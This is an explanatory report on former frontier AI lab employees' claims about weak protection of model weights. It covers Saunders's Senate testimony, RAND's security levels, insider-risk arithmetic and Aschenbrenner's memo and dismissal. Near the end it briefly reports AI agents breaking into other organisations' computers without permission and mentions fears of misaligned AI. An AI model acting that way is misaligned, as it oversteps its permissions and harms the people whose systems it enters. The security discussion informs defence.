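# What former frontier AI lab employees have said about the security of model weights

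## Model weights, who can reach them, and why outsiders rely on staff accounts

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), spend heavily to produce weights and mostly keep them private. Since 2024, former employees of these labs have said in Senate testimony, open letters and press interviews that their employers poorly protected the weights and the research behind them. The best-known claim is from William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who told a US Senate subcommittee that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

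The seriousness of such a claim depends on what a thief could have taken and what protections were in place. Reports are often unclear about both.

### Why a copy is enough

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment, or token. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the company that trained it.

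Later work on the subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, a thief would need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of layers set before training. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

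A company also cannot supervise a stolen copy of its model or take it back. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND work, said that a company's monitoring of its online service "no longer matters" once someone runs the model independently, and that a thief can remove the refusals trained into a model by training it a little further. In 2024, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Its references are to Meta's first Llama model, which leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral.

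In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, described Claude's weights as a single terabyte-sized file and said he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect it.

Some researchers doubt that leaked weights do much harm. VentureBeat quoted a Stanford policy brief that found the evidence of extra risk from openly available weights "quite limited". A stolen model also falls behind newer ones within months. Nevo answered that a theft might still save a rival state years of work, and that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears. This disagreement over how much a theft would matter has no bearing on whether an engineer could have carried one out.

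### Weights, secrets, code and user data

Algorithmic secrets, unlike weights, are unpublished knowledge of how to train a model, such as methods, code and experimental results. RAND covered them in a separate, later study, which calls them "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a file of weights as a capability that can be deployed immediately, whereas an insight improves every model that its holder goes on to build. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model. A rival who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made each of its own later models far more usable if it had the chips, data and engineers to train them.

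Training secrets are valuable because better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. They are also harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its training methods are in documents, chat messages, slides and employees' memories, and someone might learn one by overhearing a single phone call.

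Source code overlaps with algorithmic secrets because engineers write their methods as code, but a code repository need not contain model weights. Reuters reported, in a story that NDTV carried in November 2026, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository where anyone with access could see the details of many projects. OpenAI replied that the monorepo held neither all its code nor any model weights. If both statements are true, people with access to the monorepo could see a good deal of OpenAI's research but could not get the weights from it.

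The same story includes an incident that could easily be mistaken for a theft of model weights. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. A careless edit could shorten "took details about GPT-4" to "took GPT-4", which would describe a very different event. Someone who reads staff discussions learns something about how the model works but does not have the model itself, as they would if they had taken the weights.

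User data, meaning customers' records and conversations, is distinct from both weights and algorithmic secrets. Cathedral Systems, a security startup, said in late October 2026 that it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details, which are algorithmic secrets. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data accessed in the break-in included user data, namely business contact information and some basic user account records. In NDTV's account, neither mentioned weights. Saunders's claim about GPT-4, by contrast, concerned the theft of the system itself.

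### Why so many people have access

A company cannot lock the weights away, because its staff use them all day. Researchers run experiments on trained models, retrain them for particular purposes and examine their inner workings. Engineers build and tune the service through which customers send questions, and administrators maintain the underlying machines. Encryption offers limited protection, since on most systems the machine has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and anyone with enough control of the machine at that moment can take them. Chips that keep data encrypted during use (confidential computing) would reduce this risk, but Nevo said in 2024 that the hardware was not quite ready.

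He also gave the most useful public figure for how many people have access to the weights. In August 2024, he said that hundreds of people had access even at the labs he thought took security most seriously, and he accepted that in some sense they needed it for their jobs. He didn't name any companies.

To show why this troubled him, Nevo imagined a chief executive with 50 employees, each of whom the executive is 98 per cent sure would never steal the weights. If the 50 decide independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over a third, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The arithmetic is correct, but the 98 per cent is a rather pessimistic guess. With 300 people, the same calculation puts the chance of no leak below 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with RAND's one or two known leaks unless most thefts go undetected.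 The example works better as a reason to limit the number of people with access than as an estimate of how often staff steal.

Access controls are the technical rules that determine which people and programs may read, copy or change a file or system. They can also let someone use a model without being able to copy it, as with ChatGPT customers. RAND proposed a similar arrangement for staff, in which researchers can run any code they like on the weights inside a secure server, but each is limited to about one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months to take out a one-terabyte model. Compressed copies of a model still work reasonably well, so RAND advised treating the useful size as at least ten times smaller. At one-tenth the size, the theft would still take about eight years.

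In 2024, RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gave users the full weights. Its benchmark for stopping insiders would allow 100 people access that limits output, 50 people direct access on an isolated network, and 20 people the ability to make copies. The experts it consulted disagreed about such limits. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A former employee who says that "too many people" could reach the weights is therefore giving an opinion on a question experts dispute, as well as reporting a fact.

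### Permission, circumvention and intrusion

The phrase "could have stolen" can refer to any of three situations. In the simplest, the company has given an employee permission to read the weights, and the employee misuses it. No security control fails, because none blocks the copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still class giving the weights to someone else as unauthorised, because permission to work with an asset does not include permission to pass it on.

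An employee who lacks permission to reach the weights may also get around the access controls. A wrongly set permission or a forgotten second copy of the weights in a less protected place would allow this, and RAND lists both among its routes of attack. Saunders described this situation to the Senate when he spoke of vulnerabilities that would have let engineers "bypass access controls". Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to a company's systems steals from it or helps others to do so, and it covers both this case and the misuse of permission.

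An intrusion by someone with no role in the company can come to look much like an insider's work. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. An outsider who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee is allowed to do, which is why RAND expects tighter limits on staff to reduce the danger from hackers too.

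Testimony about a vulnerability can become outdated sooner than testimony about broad permissions. A company can fix a vulnerability in an afternoon, but broad permissions come from policy and working habits, and they last until management decides to accept slower research.

### The RAND scale

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs; SL2, professional hackers making opportunistic attempts; SL3, criminal syndicates and insiders; SL4, the standard operations of leading state hacking groups; and SL5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Because insiders are covered only from SL3, a company can fully meet SL2 and still have no dependable defence against its own engineers. RAND judged at the time that nobody could achieve SL5.

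### Why outsiders cannot check

A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 on that scale and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker also said that none of this is "publicly stated anywhere", so outsiders have little more to go on than this one specialist's impression.

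OpenAI stated in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, and that it was investing in safeguards against insider threats. The passage VentureBeat quoted does not give the number of OpenAI staff who could read the weights. Saunders attached to his testimony a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which current and former employees of frontier labs complained that the companies hold substantial non-public information about "the adequacy of their protective measures", with only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

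Companies have good reason for some of their silence, because a precise description of their defences would help attackers. RAND accepted that AI developers hold information about their security that they cannot responsibly publish, and its SL4 benchmark requires a company to treat details of its weight security system as sensitive. Engineers who favour openness object that a defence that depends on secrecy is weak, as Nicolas Patry of the AI company Hugging Face argued to VentureBeat. But outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence whether its defences are strong or poor.

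The absence of any reported theft from a lab is weak evidence that none took place, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the model goes on answering customers as before. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, hackers used a routine software update to plant hidden entry points in 18,000 organisations, then picked more than 200 for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo estimated that they had undetected access for about 14 months. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

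Outsiders therefore rely on people who have worked inside the labs. RAND did too. Of the 32 experts it interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four were independent experts who had previously worked at such companies. Staff can see what they themselves have access to, whether colleagues follow the rules, and how managers respond to a warning. They are much less likely to know whether an intruder has already got in, or what monitoring the security team runs without telling them.

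In this report, a "former employee" is someone who had left a frontier lab before making the statement cited. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo on Chinese espionage therefore counts as a current employee's account, because he still worked at OpenAI when he wrote it. Accounts from current staff and board members are labelled separately, because current staff could lose their jobs for speaking and board members may know only what management chose to tell them. Reporters sometimes identify sources only as "people familiar with the matter", which could mean any of these groups. Such sources count as former employees only where the reporter says so.

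## The September 2024 Senate testimony and later sworn accounts

Saunders testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law on 17 September 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, introduced him as a researcher who had spent three years on OpenAI's Alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team and looked for ways to understand and control AI systems. Blumenthal said Saunders had resigned in February 2024 because he thought the company was not preparing adequately for the systems it was trying to build. Saunders worked under OpenAI's security measures, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he helped run them.

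Saunders testified alongside Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Blumenthal swore in all four. The lightly edited text of the hearing that Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript* differs in places from Saunders's written statement.

Knowingly lying to Congress under oath risks prosecution, so Saunders's claim deserves more weight than a remark in a podcast. But he could still have been mistaken, and the oath did not require him to bring documents or explain how he knew what he said.

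### The wording of the claim

Saunders raised security while discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He expected foreign adversaries to try to steal it. He said OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously, but its internal security "was not prioritized". For "long periods of time", he said, vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and "steal the company's most advanced AI systems including GPT-4".

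Saunders alleged that many people had an opportunity to steal models. He did not say that anyone had taken one or tried to. He also gave no dates and did not describe the weakness or say who at OpenAI knew about it.

Three years ending in February 2024 would put his start at OpenAI in about early 2021. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so any period in which an engineer could have stolen that model must fall in the later part of his time there. The plural in "long periods" suggests several spells with gaps between them, which would mean that somebody fixed some of the problems and that others appeared, but this is a guess based only on the plural. "Long" could mean six weeks or a year. Either would give a thief enough time, because a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte, the size that Anthropic's security chief gave for Claude's weights, in a little over two hours.

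The word "vulnerabilities" covers anything from a bug in the software that checks permissions to a password stored where too many people could read it, and Saunders did not say which he meant. He also did not say whether anyone reported the weakness, or whether he had found it himself, heard about it from colleagues or read about it in an internal review. These sources would carry different weight. His testimony is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's defences had weaknesses than that its managers knew of particular ones and left them unfixed, although his complaint about priorities suggests the managers bore some responsibility.

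Saunders's phrase "bypass access controls" implies that OpenAI had controls and that the "hundreds" he counted could have got around them to copy GPT-4 without permission. Nevo's "hundreds", by contrast, were people to whom the companies had given access. The two statements are compatible, and some people may well be in both groups, but neither statement corroborates the other.

A thief who gets past the access controls must also move a very large file out of the company. Saunders used the word "steal", so he presumably thought this step was possible too. He didn't say whether anyone would have noticed. A security team may log large transfers without telling researchers, and an engineer who expects to be caught quickly may be less likely to attempt a theft than one who expects never to be found out.

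Saunders had less direct evidence for "hundreds" than for any other part of his claim. He could have known from his own work what he was able to reach, but to extend that to hundreds of colleagues he had to assume that they had similar permissions, or that the weakness was open to anyone on the internal network. An engineer would often be right to assume this, because companies tend to grant permissions to whole teams. But he gave no headcount, so a listener cannot tell whether "hundreds" meant nearly all of OpenAI's engineers or a minority of them.

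Saunders used the word "engineers" in his written testimony, but in Hendrix's transcript he said "employees". Taken literally, the spoken version is more damaging, because "employees" could include recruiters and lawyers, and a weakness that they could exploit would be very crude. Saunders was probably reading loosely, since he changed other words too. He wrote that the industry's incentives favour "rapid development" but said "rapid deployment", and he wrote that the public and the scientific community must be involved in decisions about risk but mentioned only the public when he spoke. A transcription error is also possible, because the transcript contains other slips, such as "GPT-01" for OpenAI's o1 model. The written version is safer to quote, since Saunders had time to choose the word and the word is narrower.

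Saunders spoke of stealing "systems" and did not use the word "weights" in either version, but the natural reading is that he meant the weights. The phrase "including GPT-4" implies that other models were exposed too, though he did not name them.

### What the senators asked

None of the seven senators who spoke at the hearing asked Saunders to substantiate the GPT-4 claim. They asked about licences for AI developers, watermarks, faked videos of election candidates, pay for journalists whose articles train models, and sexual images of children. Blumenthal asked every question that Saunders answered, but he did not ask when the vulnerabilities existed, how Saunders knew of them or whether OpenAI had since fixed them.

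Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, came closest to raising the subject of theft. He read out an earlier assurance to the subcommittee from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company tested each new system extensively and had "robust safety and monitoring systems". Hawley asked whether this was accurate, but he put the question to Toner. She replied that it could be an accurate description of what the company did, and that what mattered was how much was enough and who decided. Her answer was about safety testing, and neither of them mentioned theft.

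OpenAI had no witness at the hearing, so the transcript contains no reply from the company. Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's official page for the session, *Oversight of AI* (2024), offers only the four written statements for download and no later answers. The public record of the hearing therefore contains nothing about the claim beyond the one sentence in which Saunders made it.

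He returned to security three times when answering other questions, and explained why he thought it mattered and why he thought OpenAI had neglected it.

The first came when Blumenthal read out part of a public message by Jan Leike, the former head of the Superalignment team, who had listed security among the things OpenAI should spend more effort on. Leike had managed Saunders for much of Saunders's time at the company. Saunders told Blumenthal that OpenAI was not ready for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out new kinds of cyberattack. With such a model, he said, the company would first have to "nail security", so that nobody stole it before the company knew what it could do. The company would then have to work out how to offer the model to the public safely, and after that how to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors. The order makes sense because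 a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can hold back or restrict only its own copy of the model.

Saunders's second answer is the most informative thing he said about causes. Blumenthal had asked whether the companies' pay and promotion rewarded safety work. Saunders replied that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that on security the company was reluctant to do things that would give researchers extra work or might slow them down.

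The output limits RAND proposed for secure servers are one such measure. Saunders was one of the people such measures would have slowed, so he was well placed to see how researchers reacted to them. He was less able to see what executives discussed or why they made their decisions. He also gave no example of a measure that OpenAI had rejected, and he spoke in the present tense about a company he had left in February.

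A defender of OpenAI could accept Saunders's description but dispute his criticism. Every company trades some security for speed, and some of the experts RAND consulted thought deep cuts in access were unworkable. Saunders argued that OpenAI gave speed too much weight, not that security justified any amount of friction. To judge whether he was right, an outsider would need to know which security measures the company rejected and how much each would have slowed its work.

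In his third answer, Saunders addressed whether regulation would hold American companies back against foreign rivals such as China. He said that one way to "lose the race for everyone" would be to build an advanced system and have a foreign government steal it before its makers understood that it was dangerous. Both countries would then have the system, and each would fear the other's use of it. He doubted that a country could keep a lead "without being really careful about security". By this reasoning, the wish to keep the United States ahead, a common argument against regulation, is also a reason to want its labs to slow down enough to protect what they build.

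Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but said that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. He added that the incentives to put rapid development first "apply to the entire industry". His comments about OpenAI come from experience, but he described no other company's access controls. His claim about the industry is an inference, which assumes that companies under the same commercial pressure will neglect the same things. *A Right to Warn*, the open letter attached to his statement, describes no vulnerability.

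### Why the number of people matters

Saunders said that hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4, which sounds much worse than saying that he and two system administrators could have. Few people would have remembered the smaller claim.

Suppose that each person able to steal a model has the same small chance, *p*, of trying in a given year, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* such people tries is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in Nevo's example of the 50 employees. The middle column below uses a *p* of 0.1 per cent, or one person in a thousand each year. The columns on either side show how much the answer depends on that guess.

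| People able to steal | 0.01% each per year | 0.1% each per year | 1% each per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year, cutting the number of people from 300 to 10 reduces the yearly chance of an attempt from about 26 per cent to about 1 per cent. As long as the chances are small, the total is close to the number of people times the individual chance, so halving the number of people roughly halves the risk. This works even if the company does not know which of its engineers is dangerous.

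Nobody has a good figure for *p*, and the table shows that it matters as much as the number of people. With 300 people, the chance of at least one attempt in a year ranges from 3 per cent to 95 per cent across reasonable guesses for *p*. Over Saunders's three years there, the middle guess gives a 59 per cent chance for 300 people, so it would not be very surprising if nobody had tried.

The assumption of independence leaves out people's influence on each other and events that can push many of them at once, such as a round of dismissals, a bitter dispute about the company's direction, or a foreign intelligence service recruiting one engineer and using him to approach his friends. Clustering makes attempts rarer but more dangerous. If the 300 people formed 100 groups of three, and each group had a 0.1 per cent chance of acting together, the yearly chance of any attempt would fall to about 10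 per cent. But three colleagues are more likely to succeed than one, since one can approve what another has requested.

A company that gives ten people access can choose ten it has known for years, but the next 290 will include recent hires, so widening access probably raises the average chance that a person with access makes an attempt, as well as the number of people who could. But every attempt risks discovery, and someone who sees a colleague caught is less likely to try.

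The arithmetic is also hard to apply to what Saunders said because it counts people who are able to steal, and an engineer who does not know about a vulnerability cannot exploit it. "Hundreds" may be the number of engineers whose accounts would have worked, while only a dozen had noticed the vulnerability. In that case the insider risk at any moment was closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. The larger number would still matter for hackers, who look for such vulnerabilities and would need to take over only one of the hundreds of accounts.

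### Toner on trade secrets, April 2026

Toner returned to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026 for a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. By then she led Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 but was not an employee, and her written statement drew more on her research than on her time at the company.

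Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called AI models the companies' "crown jewels" and ranked their weights above everything else the companies have to protect, including algorithmic secrets, training data and chip designs. She said the weights file for a leading 2026 model is several terabytes, which makes exfiltrating it "non-trivial but possible".

Much of her statement dealt with distillation, which people easily confuse with model theft. A company that distils a rival's model sends it many questions through the ordinary paid service and trains its own model on the answers. Toner cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. She said that distillation cannot give a company the rival's model itself, though it can speed up parts of the company's work, and that how much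 it had helped Chinese developers was uncertain. Because the firms used the service as customers, the episode is little evidence of whether an engineer could have stolen the weights.

Toner raised a point that Saunders had not. She thought serious protection against insider threats would require close vetting and monitoring of staff, and that state employment law might discourage companies from doing it. She asked Congress to consider clarifying the law. In the terms of the table above, access controls reduce the number of people able to steal the weights, while vetting makes each person less likely to try. She warned against treating foreign staff in general as suspects, because the American industry depends heavily on them. She asked instead for "a scalpel" to identify particular people who should not have access to the most sensitive secrets.

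She did not describe OpenAI's own controls. Her source for the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, which took place while she was on the board or shortly after she left it, was a newspaper article. For the general state of security at the labs, she cited RAND's 2024 study. Little can be inferred from this omission, because confidentiality obligations may have limited what she could say in 2026. When Hawley asked about her time on the board at the 2024 hearing, she said that she could elaborate only as far as those obligations allowed. Her testimony supports the view that the labs were vulnerable to insiders, but it does not independently confirm the vulnerabilities that Saunders described.

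### Campbell in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified at a trial in 2026 in the federal court in Oakland. Unlike witnesses at a Senate hearing, she faced cross-examination. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), the lawsuit accused them of betraying OpenAI's mission as a nonprofit.

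Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. According to that day's court report in Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she told the jury that she had belonged to a team that studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and that during her years at OpenAI the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. At the end of 2024 the company told her that it was dissolving her team. Staff could look for other roles, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

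During cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, such as Microsoft had supplied to OpenAI. The lawyer was presumably suggesting that a charity with OpenAI's ambitions needed a rich commercial partner. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed the computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

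None of this concerns the security of model weights. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose, and neither side had much reason to ask who could copy GPT-4. Campbell's evidence does give context for Saunders's claim, because both described a company where commercial aims gained influence at the expense of safety work, and both linked their departure to that change. Someone who accepts their account will find it easier to believe that security suffered too, but Campbell did not say so.

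One date in Campbell's account appears to be wrong, through an error in either memory or reporting. According to Piedmont Exedra, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but Saunders had told the Senate in September of that year that the team no longer existed. The Senate record is the better guide because it dates from the time itself. Campbell had also been involved in the case before. Fortune (2025) had reported a year earlier that she was one of 12 former OpenAI employees who asked the court to consider their brief. That gave OpenAI's lawyers a reason to call her partisan, although at least one of the twelve seems to have had a financial reason to favor OpenAI. He told Fortune that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won.

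The jury also watched a recorded deposition by Natasha McCauley, who had served on OpenAI's board with Toner. She said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She was discussing Altman's candour with the board, and the report of her evidence does not mention security. Her evidence is still a reason for caution about how much any former director, including Toner, could have known about the company's access controls.

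### The New York hearing, October 2026

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned former staff and current representatives of AI companies about the technology's risks. The former staff were Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic the month before; Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI; and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), a reposted news report, describes the companies' representatives as testifying under oath. It is less clear whether the former staff did too, and their statements may not count as sworn.

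KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Coxon described a reckless culture in which the companies move fast, break things and fix them later. He said this suits a photo-sharing app but not "the most powerful technology ever built". He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Kokotajlo asked for more openness and a slower pace.

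In press reports of the hearing, none of the three discusses the theft of model weights. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the schedule ran to 14 panels with dozens of speakers, so they may have discussed it without a reporter mentioning it. Coxon's remark about fixing things later would apply to security too, but he was talking about AI development in general, and it would be a stretch to count him as a witness on who can copy Claude.

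The timing helps explain what they chose to talk about. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the New York City Council hearing followed a run of incidents in which AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had broken into other organisations' computers without permission, including those of several federal agencies. In 2024 the obvious fear was that somebody would take a model out of a lab, but by late 2026 council members were asking what the models might do by themselves.

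An exchange between Turner and Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, shows the change. Menin asked how to balance developing the most advanced models against the technology race with China. Blumenthal had asked Saunders much the same question, and Saunders had warned that a foreign government might steal a model. According to Ya Libnan, Turner answered that "China is not our only potential adversary". The other adversary he had in mind was misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it, and he said American companies were quite likely building it.

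## The 2023 memo on Chinese espionage and the dispute over its author's dismissal

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Saunders was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's technology. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his departure.

Aschenbrenner and Saunders were colleagues until Saunders resigned in February 2024, so they may have heard about the same weaknesses from the same people. Both worked under OpenAI's security measures but did not run them.

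### What is known about the memo

No copy of the memo appears to be public. Outsiders know about it from Aschenbrenner, unnamed sources and, to a very small extent, OpenAI.

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner told his friend the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the memo was about OpenAI's security, which he had thought "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*). That is how he described his view a year later, and the memo itself may have been milder or harsher. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership, most of whom called it helpful, and later to a couple of board members. He did not tell Patel which weaknesses it identified.

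In NDTV's version of a Reuters story, three people said Aschenbrenner had titled the memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and that it concerned the possibility that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. The title, taken literally, goes further and means that China already had OpenAI's research.

The memo's reported title was probably a bitter joke. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that on the current course the leading Chinese labs would be in San Francisco and London. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes a researcher at an unnamed lab whose staff joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab" because someone was probably spying on all their work. That researcher may have read the memo, or Aschenbrenner may have borrowed a joke that was already going around. The resemblance makes the reported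 title believable, but it is not evidence of spying.

OpenAI has confirmed only that Aschenbrenner raised concerns. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in July 2024 that the company appreciated them but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

### The intrusion of early 2023

The public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI more than a year later, from a New York Times story that Malaysia's The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. Two people familiar with the incident said a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

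The hacker therefore got algorithmic secrets but no weights. It is unclear how valuable the secrets were, because a staff forum might contain a complete training recipe or mostly complaints about failed experiments. The Star does not report how the hacker got in or how long the access lasted.

Executives told employees about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. The same two people said the executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. Nor did the executives think the break-in endangered the country, since they took the hacker for someone acting privately, with "no known ties" to any other state. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

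The executives' reason for not telling the public is ordinary, since American breach-notification laws mostly protect people whose personal data a company has lost, and few companies would volunteer that a hacker had read their engineers' discussions. Their reason for not telling the FBI is weaker. A company would find "no known ties" whether the hacker acted alone or worked for a government and hid it well, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out which. A private hacker can also sell stolen material to a government afterwards. The executives may still have been right about who the hacker was, and nothing public contradicts them.

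Some employees took the news as a sign that China could do the same, and began to ask how seriously OpenAI treated security. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT".

### Whether the two sides describe the same incident

Aschenbrenner told Patel that a "major security incident" occurred a few weeks after he first shared the memo with colleagues, and that this prompted him to send it to the board members. The Times took him to mean the messaging hack and wrote that he had alluded to it on a podcast.

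OpenAI's reply makes that hard to accept. Bourgeois objected to his description of the company's defences, "notably this incident", which she said OpenAI had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined. That sentence appears in Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* but not in the Star's copy of the story.

| Who gave the account | When the incident happened | When board members received the memo |
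|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, to Patel | A few weeks after he first shared the memo | After the incident |
| Unnamed sources in The Star | Early 2023; executives told staff in April | After the hack |
| OpenAI, in Silicon UK | Before he joined the company | No date given |
| Unnamed sources in NDTV | 2023 | Later in 2023, after the hack |

Aschenbrenner's remarks support OpenAI's account of when he joined. He told Patel that the company dismissed him just before his "cliff", when a new employee's first shares vest, usually a year after starting. If his cliff was at one year, his dismissal in April 2024 means that he joined no earlier than about April 2023. He also belonged to the original Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023. He could hardly have written an internal memo a few weeks before a hack in early 2023.

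If Aschenbrenner gave the events in the right order, the hack therefore cannot be the incident he described. Most likely there were two incidents, and nobody has publicly described the second, which would have happened in the later part of 2023. Patel's transcript provides some support for this. In a footnote to Aschenbrenner's remark, Patel writes that an item he had previously linked there "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", but he does not identify the item or the incident.

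Aschenbrenner may also have confused the order of events, or heard about the earlier hack only after he wrote the memo. But he said that the incident prompted him to go to the board and that the board's questions led to his reprimand, and people usually remember why they were reprimanded.

The newspaper accounts fit either explanation, because "after the hack" could mean the next day or nine months later. Fortune (2024) went further and reported that the breach led him to write to the board, which is right only if the hack and his incident were the same event. If they were different events, Bourgeois's statement was a response to a question about the hack and left open what happened in his incident.

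Toner was a director in early 2023, so if OpenAI's account is right, she was probably among the directors the company told about the hack.

### The dismissal

According to Aschenbrenner, the board "hassled leadership about security" after he sent it the memo, and within days the leadership let him know that it was very unhappy with him. He received a formal warning from human resources, where a staff member told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He conceded to Patel that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

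In spring 2024 a company lawyer called him in for a talk that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked about his views on AGI, how much security it required and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked about his and his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done during Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. The company went through his files and then dismissed him for leaking.

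Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but the outsiders could not open it. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for its Superalignment work. He also said colleagues shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time.

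He said OpenAI also complained that he did not at first remember whom he had sent the document to, and that he had discussed with outsiders his view that AGI would become a government project.

The memo played a smaller part in the dismissal than some reports suggested. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that he was being fired, rather than just warned, "because of the security memo". When Patel asked him to clarify, he said this referred to the warning he had already received over the memo. By his account, OpenAI gave the leak as the offence and the earlier warning as a reason for the heavier penalty. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, does not mention the leak.

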